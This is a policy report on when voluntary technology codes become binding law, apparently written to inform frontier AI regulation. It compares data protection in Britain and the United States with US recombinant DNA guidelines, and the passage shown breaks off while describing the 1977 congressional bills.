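# When voluntary technology governance becomes binding law: historical cases and the timing of frontier AI rules

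## What counts as a voluntary phase and as hardening

Governments often respond to a new technology with principles, codes of conduct and pledges, and pass laws later or not at all. In 1972 a British government committee set out principles for handling personal information on computers, and in 1984 Parliament passed a Data Protection Act based on similar principles. A committee advising the US government set out comparable principles in 1973. Congress applied them to federal agencies the next year, but half a century later it had not passed a general law holding private companies to them.

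*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules around the world, describes early AI governance as also being mostly soft law, such as national strategies, voluntary guidelines for providers and international texts like the OECD AI Principles. Legislatures are now deciding how much of this to turn into binding law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They have little evidence to draw on, and some of it comes from what happened to earlier voluntary schemes. Comparing those schemes requires consistent definitions.

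Soft law here means principles, codes, guidance or pledges that set expectations but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Binding rules, also called hard law, are statutes, regulations or directives backed by legal penalties or orders. Soft law can still be enforced indirectly, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives two examples in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). The top academic journals publish stem cell research only from scientists who show that they follow agreed standards, and courts can hold a company liable for harm after it ignored principles well established in its industry. This pressure may well change behaviour more than a weak statute would, but it comes from publishers, insurers and general liability law, so the standards themselves remain soft law.

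A voluntary phase is the period in which a government relies mainly on soft law to govern a technology. It runs from the first adopted code or principles to the first binding rule on the same matter. Hardening ends this phase, when binding rules replace the voluntary scheme or give it legal backing.

### Three dimensions of legalisation

A plain division into binding and non-binding hides a lot. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split the legal character of a rule into three properties, each a matter of degree:

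- Obligation: whether the rule legally binds the people or states it addresses.
- Precision: whether it defines unambiguously what they must do, may do or must not do.
- Delegation: whether third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, used the same properties in a companion article to define hard and soft law. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, report the definition, hard law is binding, precise (or open to being made precise by courts and regulators) and delegated to someone with power to interpret it. Soft law begins as soon as any of the three weakens. The properties vary independently, and international agreements show most of the combinations. These are some of the ratings that Abbott and colleagues gave:

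| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, adopted at the Rio conference, 1992 | Low | High | Moderate |
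| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

The two ozone agreements hardened the regime only by making its rules more precise. The 1985 convention already bound its parties, but mostly in general language that urged action. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, but states still delegated almost no authority to enforce them. Human rights law hardened on all three dimensions. The Universal Declaration was aspirational and fairly vague, and the later covenant on civil and political rights made the obligations binding, spelled them out and set up modest institutions.

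This scheme was built for treaties between states, but with some adjustment it also fits domestic technology rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, adopt it for AI, though mainly for the international side. Within a country, courts and agencies usually exist already, so a statute tends to raise obligation and delegation together, and precision is the property most likely to lag. The US Sherman Antitrust Act is the classic case, since its ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade is vague and judges have supplied the detail. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is somewhat similar. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, it leaves AI companies to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies power to verify the companies'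 claims. A year after the law passed, it was still unsettled how detailed the companies' documents must be.

A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a 55 mile per hour limit. Abbott and colleagues also distinguish legalisation from a rule's content and effect, so a declaration and a statute could contain the same text and differ only in legal force. That distinction is needed to ask whether a law changed anything that the voluntary code had not already changed.

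Some lawyers reject the sliding scale. Jan Klabbers, for example, argues that law cannot be more or less binding. Shaffer and Pollack reply that he is right from the perspective of a judge, who must treat an instrument as binding or not, but wrong from that of negotiators, who can choose in advance among many points on the scale. This report uses both views. Obligation is the dimension that usually comes with a date, so it determines when a voluntary phase ends. Precision and delegation help describe how much the new law changed. A scheme that adds detail or an outside auditor while staying voluntary has gained precision or delegation, but it has not hardened in the sense used below.

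### Five outcomes

A voluntary scheme can end up in one of five ways.

- Codification, where binding rules take over the content largely unchanged. In 2024 three guidelines from Britain's 2018 code for connected devices became legal duties.
- Replacement by different law. Wall Street dealers published a voluntary framework for overseeing their derivatives business in 1995, and Congress in 2010 passed a statute built around central clearing instead.
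- Co-regulation, where industry writes or follows a code and a statute gives that code legal effect. SB 53 is a recent example.
- Persistence as soft law. Marchant took part in discussions of nanotechnology in the mid-2000s where some people insisted that only hard law would do; in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.
- Abandonment. South Korea's government began a robot ethics charter in 2007, and Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that no final version had ever appeared online.

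Distinguishing codification from replacement takes some judgement. A workable test is whether a company that had honestly followed the voluntary scheme would have had to change much once the law applied. Persistence is also ambiguous, because a scheme can stay voluntary either because it works well enough that nobody wants a law or because many people want one but cannot pass it.

The same principles can also harden for only some organizations, as when the American privacy principles became law for federal agencies but stayed voluntary for most private businesses. The founders' intentions don't settle whether a code counts as a voluntary phase. When a committee of Britain's House of Lords recommended an ethical code for AI in 2018, it said the code could in time provide a basis for statute. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but think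 it is often preferable in its own right.

### Why governments begin with soft law

Much of the writing on this comes from Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez. Both regard soft law as a necessary stopgap, which may have influenced their account of slow legislatures. Their account is still plausible, and they give four fairly separate reasons.

Voluntary codes are quicker to make and change than statutes. Any organisation can write a code and revise it as it goes. Gutierrez said in Carnegie Council's podcast *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021) that a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign and the interested parties to go along.

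Regulators also rely on soft law when they don't yet know enough to write binding rules. On the same podcast, Marchant recalled an off-the-record meeting about nanotechnology with US federal agencies some 15 years earlier. Every agency there expected to depend on soft law in the short term, because regulations would first require definitions and measurement methods, which would take about ten years to put in place.

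Sometimes governments know what rule they want but lack the votes to make it binding. Abbott and colleagues mention a European social charter that every member of the EC Council except Britain adopted in non-binding form, because a binding version needed unanimity and Britain would have vetoed it. Supporters intended the charter to guide later legislation.

Finally, soft law can apply across borders. Companies in any country can choose to follow a technical standard from an international engineering body, while a statute mostly applies only within the country that passed it. This matters more than usual for AI because governments also worry that acting alone will push development elsewhere.

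These reasons fade at different rates, so it is useful to identify which one applied in each case. Regulators should become less ignorant of a technology as they study it. But the majority needed to pass a law can be missing for decades, until a trigger, meaning some event or pressure, moves the government from considering legislation to introducing it.

Speed and ignorance together produce what Marchant and others call the pacing problem, the claim that technology develops faster than legislatures can respond to it. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, call it "legal lag" and add that AI makes it worse by having so many uses and ignoring national borders. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept the problem but think delay is only part of it. In their view, legislatures and regulators struggle to translate legal requirements into technical ones, so a faster parliament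 would still lack adequate tools. (Their remedy is to have governments license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy.)

The pacing problem is hard to dispute as a description, but it does much less to explain why some governments legislate years before others. British and American lawmakers faced much the same computers in the 1970s and 1980s. In January 2019, Marchant thought it safe to predict that comprehensive AI regulation would not arrive for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a disaster. Five years may well count as "some time", so the forecast holds up. But Congress faced the same technology and had passed nothing comparable, so the speed of AI does not explain why the EU acted first.

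### The Arizona State University database

A team led by Gutierrez and Marchant at Arizona State University produced what was then the largest count of AI soft law. Their scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field, found 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019. To be included, according to their *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, a programme had to set substantive expectations that government could not directly enforce, emphasise the governance of some AI method or application, and date from no later than 31 December 2019. The team described each programme with 14 variables and labelled its text using 93 themes and sub-themes.

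Governments were the largest single source of AI soft law programmes. Gutierrez and Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, attributes 36% of programmes, or roughly 230, to the public sector and 21% to alliances of government, companies and non-profits. *Soft law 2.0*, another summary of the project, reports that governments acting alone produced 51% of European programmes but 24% of American ones, where private companies produced 23%. So the common picture of soft law as industry regulating itself is wrong for AI, at least up to 2019.

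Only about 30% of programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. These means included staff training, internal committees and a dedicated budget, as well as verification by third parties, so the share with such verification is presumably well below 30%.

The database has limits that matter for questions of timing. The search covered mainly English-language material, with some use of Google Translate. More than half of the entries, 344, are recommendations or strategies, which are often unlike a code that a company could follow or break. About 90% date from 2017 to 2019, so most were very recent when the count ended, and all of them predate the pledges that frontier AI companies made from 2023. Most importantly, the database records what organisations had published at one point in time, so it cannot show how many of the 634 entries later became law. Finding that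 out requires following individual schemes over time.

### Counting rules and choice of cases

In the cases below, the voluntary phase begins when a government, or a body acting for it, first issues principles or a code on the matter, or publicly relies on a code written by industry or scientists. A company's own principles do not begin the phase.

The voluntary phase ends when the first binding rule on the same matter is enacted in the same jurisdiction. For a statute, the end date is the date of signature, royal assent or final adoption; for an agency's directive, it is the date of issue. Failed or vetoed bills do not end the phase, and neither does pressure from insurers or journals. A law that covers only part of a field ends the phase for that part.

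The lag is the time between the two dates. Companies often get a further period before their duties apply. This commencement lag is counted separately because a government can legislate quickly and still leave a technology without enforceable rules for years.

Cases with no binding rule by December 2026 stay in the comparison, with their lag given as "at least" the number of years elapsed by then. Dropping them would make legislation look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the ones still without a binding rule.

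Most of the disagreement about lags comes from the choice of start date. The lag for the EU's AI Act of 2024 is 23 years if counted from 2001, the date of the oldest programme in the Arizona database, and about five if counted from the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. For the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the lag is less than a year if counted from the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. The choice depends on what counts as "the same matter", and someone who wants to show that governments act too slowly or too quickly can usually find a start date to suit. Where a case has more than one defensible start date, anyone reporting the lag should say which one they used.

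The cases are data protection, genetic engineering, over-the-counter derivatives, online safety, cybersecurity and frontier AI. In each, governments relied on voluntary schemes long enough to leave a record, and the outcomes vary. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) similarly examines four fields, including nanotechnology and the life sciences. Marchant later summed up those case studies as "a really mixed record".

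These cases lean heavily towards Britain, the United States and the EU, and towards technologies that became important enough for legislators to fight over. They include few schemes that died quietly, as the Korean charter seems to have done. This selection bias makes causes hard to judge and would make the average lag across these cases a poor forecast for the next technology.

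## Data protection in Britain and the United States

Britain's voluntary phase for personal data held on computers lasted twelve years. The government published the report of a Committee on Privacy chaired by Sir Kenneth Younger on 12 July 1972, according to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament. The Data Protection Act received royal assent on 12 July 1984. Four governments dealt with the subject in between, and for most of that time none of them treated it as urgent.

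### Younger's ten principles

The government set up the committee in May 1970 and limited it to examining private organisations. A Labour Home Secretary and then his Conservative successor refused the committee's requests to examine government computers too. One of the official reasons, according to *Data Processing and Individual Freedom* (Lloyd, 1988), was that the government might work out a code of conduct for its own computers.

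The committee found very little concrete evidence of misuse, less than for any other intrusion it studied, and concluded that private companies' computers were not yet a threat to privacy. But it worried that computers could build detailed profiles of people, combine records from different sources and expose a great deal at once to anyone who gained unauthorised access. It therefore proposed ten principles for computer users to adopt voluntarily, and suggested that each organisation consider making one person responsible for keeping to them.

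The Younger committee did ask for one statute, which would have created a standing commission to receive complaints, follow developments and recommend further safeguards. Lord Byers, a member of the committee, told the House of Lords in June 1973 that the commission should also review the ten principles and consider the case for backing them with legislation (Hansard, 1973). So the committee intended the voluntary phase as a period of observation that might end in legislation.

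No government created the commission, and nobody did the monitoring. As Hansard's *Privacy (Younger Report)* (1973) records, the Home Secretary told the Commons that the principles already largely underlay practice on the government's own computers, and that he would publish his conclusions in a White Paper later that year. The White Paper appeared in December 1975. It is unknown how many companies adopted the principles in the meantime. McBride (1984), in *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks*, thought that some data users already respected such standards voluntarily, but estimates of the number of systems ranged from 80,000 to half a million. This voluntary scheme is hard to call a success or a failure, because nobody counted the organisations it addressed, let alone those that complied.

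Rules for credit files became law quickly, after about two years. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 gave people a right to see the information that credit reference agencies held about them and required the agencies to hold a licence. The harm was easy to picture, since a wrong entry could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. It probably mattered more that ministers were already preparing a consumer credit bill for other reasons and could add Younger's recommendation to it.

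### From White Paper to statute

The 1975 White Paper committed the Labour government to legislate. It still reported no evidence of actual abuse but concluded that computer users "can no longer remain the sole judges" of their own safeguards. Ministers promised statutory standards, with Younger's principles as the starting point, and a permanent agency to enforce them. They appointed another committee, chaired by Sir Norman Lindop, the director of Hatfield Polytechnic, to work out the details.

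Lindop's committee finished in June 1978. It restated the principles as a list of seven and recommended an independent authority with several members, which would register everyone using a computer to handle personal information. The committee accepted that a hospital or a bank could not work out what to do from principles this broad. It therefore proposed about 50 statutory codes of practice, each written for a particular kind of user, which would have added the precision that Younger's list lacked.

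By then some members of the Younger committee were losing patience. In April 1978 Byers, one of those members, complained in the Lords of "very slow progress" since 1972, and the minister replied that more reports were on the way (Hansard, 1978). In January 1979 the government responded to the Lindop report with another round of consultation. A Conservative government took office that May, promising to cut public spending and the number of independent public bodies, and the authority Lindop had proposed would have been one of these.

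Soft law was still an option in 1980. On 31 July an MP asked the Home Office whether it would publish voluntary codes of practice for computer files, and the minister, Timothy Raison, replied that the Home Secretary was bearing the proposal in mind (Hansard, 1980). On 19 March 1981 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, announced that the government had decided in principle to legislate. His statement took Younger's principles as its starting point, as the 1975 White Paper had, but ruled out an independent authority and stressed keeping costs down (Hansard, 1981).

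The Home Office originally planned to run the register itself. Critics objected that the department was responsible for the police and for some of the most sensitive files in the country. A second White Paper in April 1982 proposed an independent registrar instead. The first bill reached the Lords in December 1982 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 1983 election. The new government introduced an amended version within weeks, which became the 1984 Act.

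People had to wait for their new rights. The Act let the Home Secretary choose its starting date and delayed most of the registrar's enforcement powers for about two years after that. It came fully into force in November 1987, more than three years after it was passed.

### What survived into the Act

Most of Younger's list did survive, though often in different words.

| Younger's principle, 1972 | Where it went in the 1984 Act |
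|---|---|
| Hold information for a specific purpose and do not use it for others without authority | Second and third principles |
| Confine access to authorised people | Eighth principle, on security |
| Collect and hold the minimum necessary | Fourth principle: adequate, relevant and not excessive |
| In statistical systems, separate identities from the other data | No principle; a partial exemption for research data whose results identify nobody |
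| Have arrangements for telling people what is held about them | Seventh principle, as a right of access |
| Specify the level of security in advance | Eighth principle: appropriate security measures |
| Monitor the system for security violations | No separate principle |
| Set time limits on keeping information | Sixth principle: no longer than necessary |
| Keep data accurate, and be able to correct and update it | Fifth principle, with correction also in the seventh |
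| Take care in coding value judgements | No principle, though the Act covered recorded opinions |

The Act's first principle, that organisations must obtain and process information fairly and lawfully, had no counterpart in Younger's 1972 list. Lloyd regards this as the main gap in the list, which was written as if organisations already had the data. A 1973 resolution of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body separate from the European Community, included a ban on unfair collection but was otherwise much like Younger's list. The Council's 1981 data protection convention then supplied the text for the Act. Whitelaw said the Act's eight principles came from the convention and originated in Younger.

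The Act's content comes close to codification by the test set out earlier, which is whether an honest follower of the voluntary scheme would have had to change much. Lloyd thought that complying with Younger's principles required little change to existing practice, except perhaps in telling people what was held about them. The Act added enforcement by requiring organisations to register their data and purposes, and by making it a crime to hold personal data on computer without registering. It also covered the public sector, which Younger had not been allowed to examine.

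The principles stayed about as vague as before. Leon Brittan, who succeeded Whitelaw as Home Secretary, told MPs in the debate recorded in Hansard as *Data Protection Bill* that they were too general for courts to enforce directly. The registrar would decide what a principle required in a given case and serve a notice, and ignoring the notice was the offence. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation and delegation rose considerably while precision barely changed. Lindop's 50 codes would have raised precision too, but ministers had dropped them.

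### How far trade explains the Act

The usual explanation for the Act is that pressure from foreign trade forced a reluctant government to pass it. McBride gave this explanation the year the Act passed, and there is much to support it. But the convention was less coercive than people sometimes suggest.

The Council of Europe opened the treaty, often known as Convention 108, for signature in January 1981. Countries that joined had to bring their own law up to its standards. In return, Article 12 barred members from blocking data flows to one another on privacy grounds alone, a protection that countries outside the treaty did not have. Lloyd reads the article as implicitly permitting members to act against states with inadequate laws, which he compares to putting them in quarantine. McBride goes further and says the convention forbade transfers to such states, which seems too strong. In practice,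 governments got the power to block transfers from their own national statutes, and the convention limited their use of it against other members.

Britain signed the convention but could not ratify it without a data protection law. The convention came into force in October 1985, fifteen months after the Act, so during the years when ministers were deciding, the only threat it posed to British companies was future exclusion.

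The immediate losses came from other countries' national laws. Under a 1973 statute, Swedish authorities had already stopped British firms from processing Swedes' health and financial data because Britain lacked adequate safeguards. In March 1980 an industrialist wrote to *The Times* that countries with privacy laws were coming to see Britain as a "pirate offshore data haven". The industrialist noted that only three of the European Community's nine members, Britain, Ireland and Italy, had neither a law nor firm plans for one. Computer companies began to lobby for legislation alongside the National Council for Civil Liberties, an alliance that both Lloyd and McBride call unholy.

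Ministers were open about the commercial motive. When Whitelaw moved the first bill in April 1983, he said it was meant to reassure the public and to protect Britain's trading position. "We must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom," he said (Hansard, 1983). He added that even a government unconvinced of the case for a law would have had to follow European practice. Brittan likewise wanted Britain in what he called the "European data protection club". *The Data Protection Bill* (1983), a briefing note from the Conservative Research Department, warned that companies might move abroad if other countries refused to send data to Britain.

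A government had promised a statute and an agency in the 1975 White Paper, more than four years before the letter to *The Times*, so trade does not fully explain the 1984 Act. Kenneth Baker, a Conservative MP, had introduced a bill in 1969 with a registrar, compulsory notification and a right for people to see their data. Lloyd found that the 1984 Act was not radically different from Baker's bill. Civil libertarians, backbenchers and two official committees had put the subject on the agenda and worked out most of the design without help from foreign regulators.

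They could not get a government to spend parliamentary time on it. There was no computer scandal to help them, and both Whitelaw and Brittan conceded that known abuses were few. Raison said in 1982 that no constituent had raised data protection with him in twelve years. The closest thing to a scandal came that February, when *The Sun* showed how easily a private detective could obtain the medical and bank records of Michael Meacher, a Labour MP. Margaret Thatcher promised a White Paper within the year, and one appeared in April. But Whitelaw had announced legislation eleven months before the story ran, and the detective seems to have got most of the records from paper files, which the Act did not cover.

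Trade therefore seems to have triggered the legislation, though the proposal was already years old. The sequence of events fits this explanation. The government was still considering voluntary codes in July 1980, the OECD issued international guidelines in September, the convention followed in January 1981, and the government promised a bill in March. But ministers' statements may overstate the role of trade. Their party disliked regulation, and they had to persuade their own backbenchers to accept a compulsory register while the Confederation of British Industry complained that it would catch harmless businesses, so they had good reason to emphasize exports. Whitelaw also cited consultations that had found broad acceptance of some statutory control.

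The trade motive may also explain why the Act did so little beyond what ratification required. McBride called it an attempt to do the minimum, citing the exclusion of paper files and the breadth of the exemptions. Whitelaw denied this and said the exemptions stopped well short of what the convention allowed. Both could be right, since a government can forgo some of the exemptions a treaty allows and still take none of its optional steps.

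### Counting privacy notices on American websites

The United States began from similar principles, which Congress applied to federal agencies in 1974. But Congress regulated private companies one sector at a time, as it had already done for credit reporting in 1970. Lloyd quotes an American official who observed the drafting of Convention 108 and complained that it was a scheme for regulating computers that treated individual privacy as secondary.

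The Clinton administration applied this approach to the internet. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* of July 1997 asked industry to lead on privacy by regulating itself. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, connects the *Framework* to the Federal Communications Commission's practice, since around 1970, of generally leaving computer services outside the rules it applied to telephone companies. For commercial websites, 1997 is a sensible start to the voluntary phase, though starting from the 1973 principles would make the lag 24 years longer.

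Unlike the British government, American regulators checked what companies were doing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, judged websites against four principles. A site should tell visitors what data it collected (notice), let them decide on further uses of their data (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and protect it (security). The FTC surveyed websites itself in 1998 and 2000. In between, it relied on an industry-funded survey by Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University.

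| Survey | Sites sampled | Posted any privacy disclosure | Did more than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 commercial sites | 14% | About 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy |
| Georgetown, 1999 | 361 of the busier sites | 66% | About 10% addressed all four principles |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 sites with substantial traffic | 88% | 20% addressed all four, at least in part |
| FTC, 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 100% | 42% addressed all four, at least in part |

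In 1998 the FTC also looked at 212 sites aimed at children. It found that 89% collected personal information and 54% posted some kind of disclosure, but fewer than 10% gave parents any control over what happened to the data. The agency asked Congress to legislate for children at once. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998, within five months of the report and about fifteen months after the *Framework*. The Act required sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It also let companies comply by following FTC-approved industry guidelines, which made it partly co-regulation. As with British credit files, a narrow group with an obvious claim to protection got a binding rule early, while the general public did not.

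For adults, the FTC threatened legislation instead. In July 1998 its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that new government powers would be necessary unless industry had effective self-regulation working by the end of the year. The next summer, after seeing the Georgetown figures, the agency advised against legislation for the time being. But in May 2000 it voted three to two to ask Congress to write all four principles into law.

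### One set of figures, two readings

The share of sites with a privacy notice had risen from 14% to 88% in two years. Most of the commissioners took this as a reason to legislate, while the dissenters saw it as self-regulation succeeding remarkably quickly. Orson Swindle, who dissented outright, thought the majority had played down the progress and not weighed the costs of a law. Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, objected among other things to imposing all four principles on everyone.

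The majority looked first at what the notices contained. A site could count as having a disclosure if it posted a single sentence about its practices, even one saying that it shared data freely. Only a fifth of sites in the wider sample addressed all four principles even partly. Just 8% displayed a seal from one of the schemes that were supposed to check compliance, so most notices had no outside body vouching for them. The surveys also recorded only what sites said, so they could not show whether sites followed their stated practices.

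The optimists' view also has some merit. Posting a notice brought a company within reach of existing law, because the FTC could already sue companies for deception if they broke promises to customers. It had brought such a case against GeoCities, a web hosting company, in 1998. Thierer argues more generally that soft law should be judged against the realistic alternative, which is often no governance at all, and by that standard a rise of 74 percentage points is large.

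But the surveys somewhat exaggerate the rise, because the 1998 survey drew on commercial sites in general and the later ones on sites with more visitors, which were probably more likely to have lawyers and privacy policies. More importantly, the increase came while the FTC was threatening to seek a law. It is good evidence that companies will post notices under such a threat (a later section covers formal models of this), but much weaker evidence that they would have done so without one, or that they would ever have moved from posting notices to giving people access to their data, which costs more.

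The vote did not settle policy. George W. Bush became president in 2001 and appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, who announced that October that it was too soon for general privacy legislation. Muris doubted that anyone yet knew how to write a workable law, and promised to increase by half the agency's resources for enforcing existing laws. No new survey had prompted the reversal. The new officials drew a different conclusion from the evidence of 2000, which was still the best available.

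### California and the federal stalemate

California passed binding rules that Congress did not. In 2003 it required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, which more or less codified what most sites were already doing. Its Consumer Privacy Act of June 2018 went well beyond notice, giving residents the right to learn what a business had collected about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. Those rights took effect in January 2020.

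A ballot initiative prompted the legislature to act in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law directly to voters that November, and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by a deadline in late June. Legislators passed one in about a week. Companies that disliked the bill still preferred it to the initiative, because a law passed by voters would have been much harder to amend. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data had broken in March, which probably helped the initiative's chances at the polls.

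Virginia followed in 2021, and by the end of 2025 nineteen states, counting California, had general consumer privacy laws. Congress had not passed one, although the FTC had resumed recommending it in 2012. The closest attempt, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022 but never reached a full House vote. A successor bill failed in June 2024, when the same committee cancelled the session scheduled to consider it. The federal lag for commercial websites, counted from 1997, is at least 28 years.

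Both bills ran into the same two disputes. The first was over federal preemption, which Californians in particular resisted because it would have replaced their stronger state law. Preemption has since come up again over state AI laws. The second was over whether individuals could sue companies themselves or had to leave enforcement to officials. The participants disagree about who should write and enforce the law, but hardly any of them still argue that privacy notices are enough.

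### Why the two countries diverged

Political institutions account for part of the difference. A British government with a majority can normally pass a bill, so the long delay in Britain came from governments being slow to decide on a law. American supporters of a law have to win over committees, both chambers and a president at roughly the same time. The early sectoral statutes may have made this harder by protecting children and borrowers, whose cases were the easiest to argue, which left fewer natural supporters for a general law.

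Trade is the more revealing comparison because the United States faced similar pressure and found a way around it. A 1995 European Union directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. American officials negotiated the Safe Harbor arrangement, which the European Commission accepted in July 2000, two months after the FTC's divided vote. Companies could keep receiving European data if they publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the FTC could sue those that broke the promise. Europe's top court struck down the arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and each time the two sides negotiated another.

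Britain had no such offer in 1981, because Convention 108 required a change in domestic law. British computer companies that wanted European business therefore needed a statute. American companies could get the same access by signing up to a code, so they had little reason to press Congress for a law until after 2018, when state laws began to multiply. Many of them now ask for a federal statute, usually on condition that it overrides state laws.

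## Genetic engineering and synthetic DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In the early 1970s, some of these scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes, toxins or antibiotic resistance.

The first rules for recombinant DNA, unlike Britain's principles for personal data, addressed a small profession. Its members mostly knew one another and relied on public money, which made a voluntary scheme much easier to run.

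### From a pause to guidelines

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). The first kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that they were judging potential risks, since hardly any experimental data existed. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines.

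Nobody could enforce the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Some Europeans suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard colleagues worry that the Americans would keep exploiting their early results while everyone else stopped.

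About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that most of it should go ahead with containment matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were still too dangerous to do. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) added that safeguards should be strictest at the beginning and change as assessments of the risk changed. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that only four or five people voted against the statement, but two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter asking for the pause.

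The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. The American voluntary phase therefore starts in February 1975. NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice on an open bench |
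| P2 | Restricted access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that throws a lot of droplets into the air |
| P3 | Controlled entry and inward airflow; all work with open vessels inside safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated, sealed facility with airtight cabinets, glove ports and showers |

A second scale, EK1 to EK3, covered biological containment. At EK1, scientists used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The higher levels required versions of K-12 that were very unlikely to survive outside the lab, for example because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature.

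The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement from NIH, gives the example of putting a harmless piece of a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. The Asilomar wording allowed this with minimal containment, while the guidelines required P3 or P4 containment.

### Enforcement through grants

NIH could make laboratories follow the guidelines because it paid for their work. A grantee or contractor that broke the guidelines would lose its funding. Each institution also had to set up a committee to check proposed experiments. Other federal agencies that funded this research soon adopted the same rules.

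Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, insisted that these were guidelines without the force of regulations. He recalled that their verbs were mostly "shoulds", with some "shalls" added after a public hearing (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). They therefore count as soft law, but the difference would have mattered little to a university department that depended on federal grants. NIH (1976) also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures, the same kind of indirect pressure that Marchant describes for stem cell research.

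Companies had no grants to lose by ignoring the guidelines, which bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. At first the guidelines did not mention the private sector. NIH had considered a statute in its impact statement, and thought it would cover everyone uniformly but take a long time to pass and be hard to revise as knowledge grew. NIH also doubted codes without sanctions, and expected the high level of compliance with the Asilomar statement to erode.

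The guidelines themselves barely changed for two and a half years, even though the worry had been that law would be inflexible. Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision within six months. But NIH had not written a procedure for changing them, and each draft had to go through hearings, an environmental assessment and a review by lawyers at NIH's parent department. The revision of December 1978 lowered most containment levels, exempted the safest experiments and added a procedure for amendments. After that, NIH updated the guidelines about every three months. How quickly they could change therefore depended more on having a workable amendment procedure than on being voluntary.

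### Congress and Cambridge

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which concluded in 1977 that covering every private laboratory would require a new statute. Members of Congress were already writing bills. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, NIH official Bernard Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977, while Fredrickson counts 12 for the whole two-year Congress. None reached the floor of either chamber.

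The bills differed widely. Kennedy's would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them from outside biology, to oversee the research. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the commission would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a much milder House bill that would simply have applied NIH's safety requirements to public and private work for two years.

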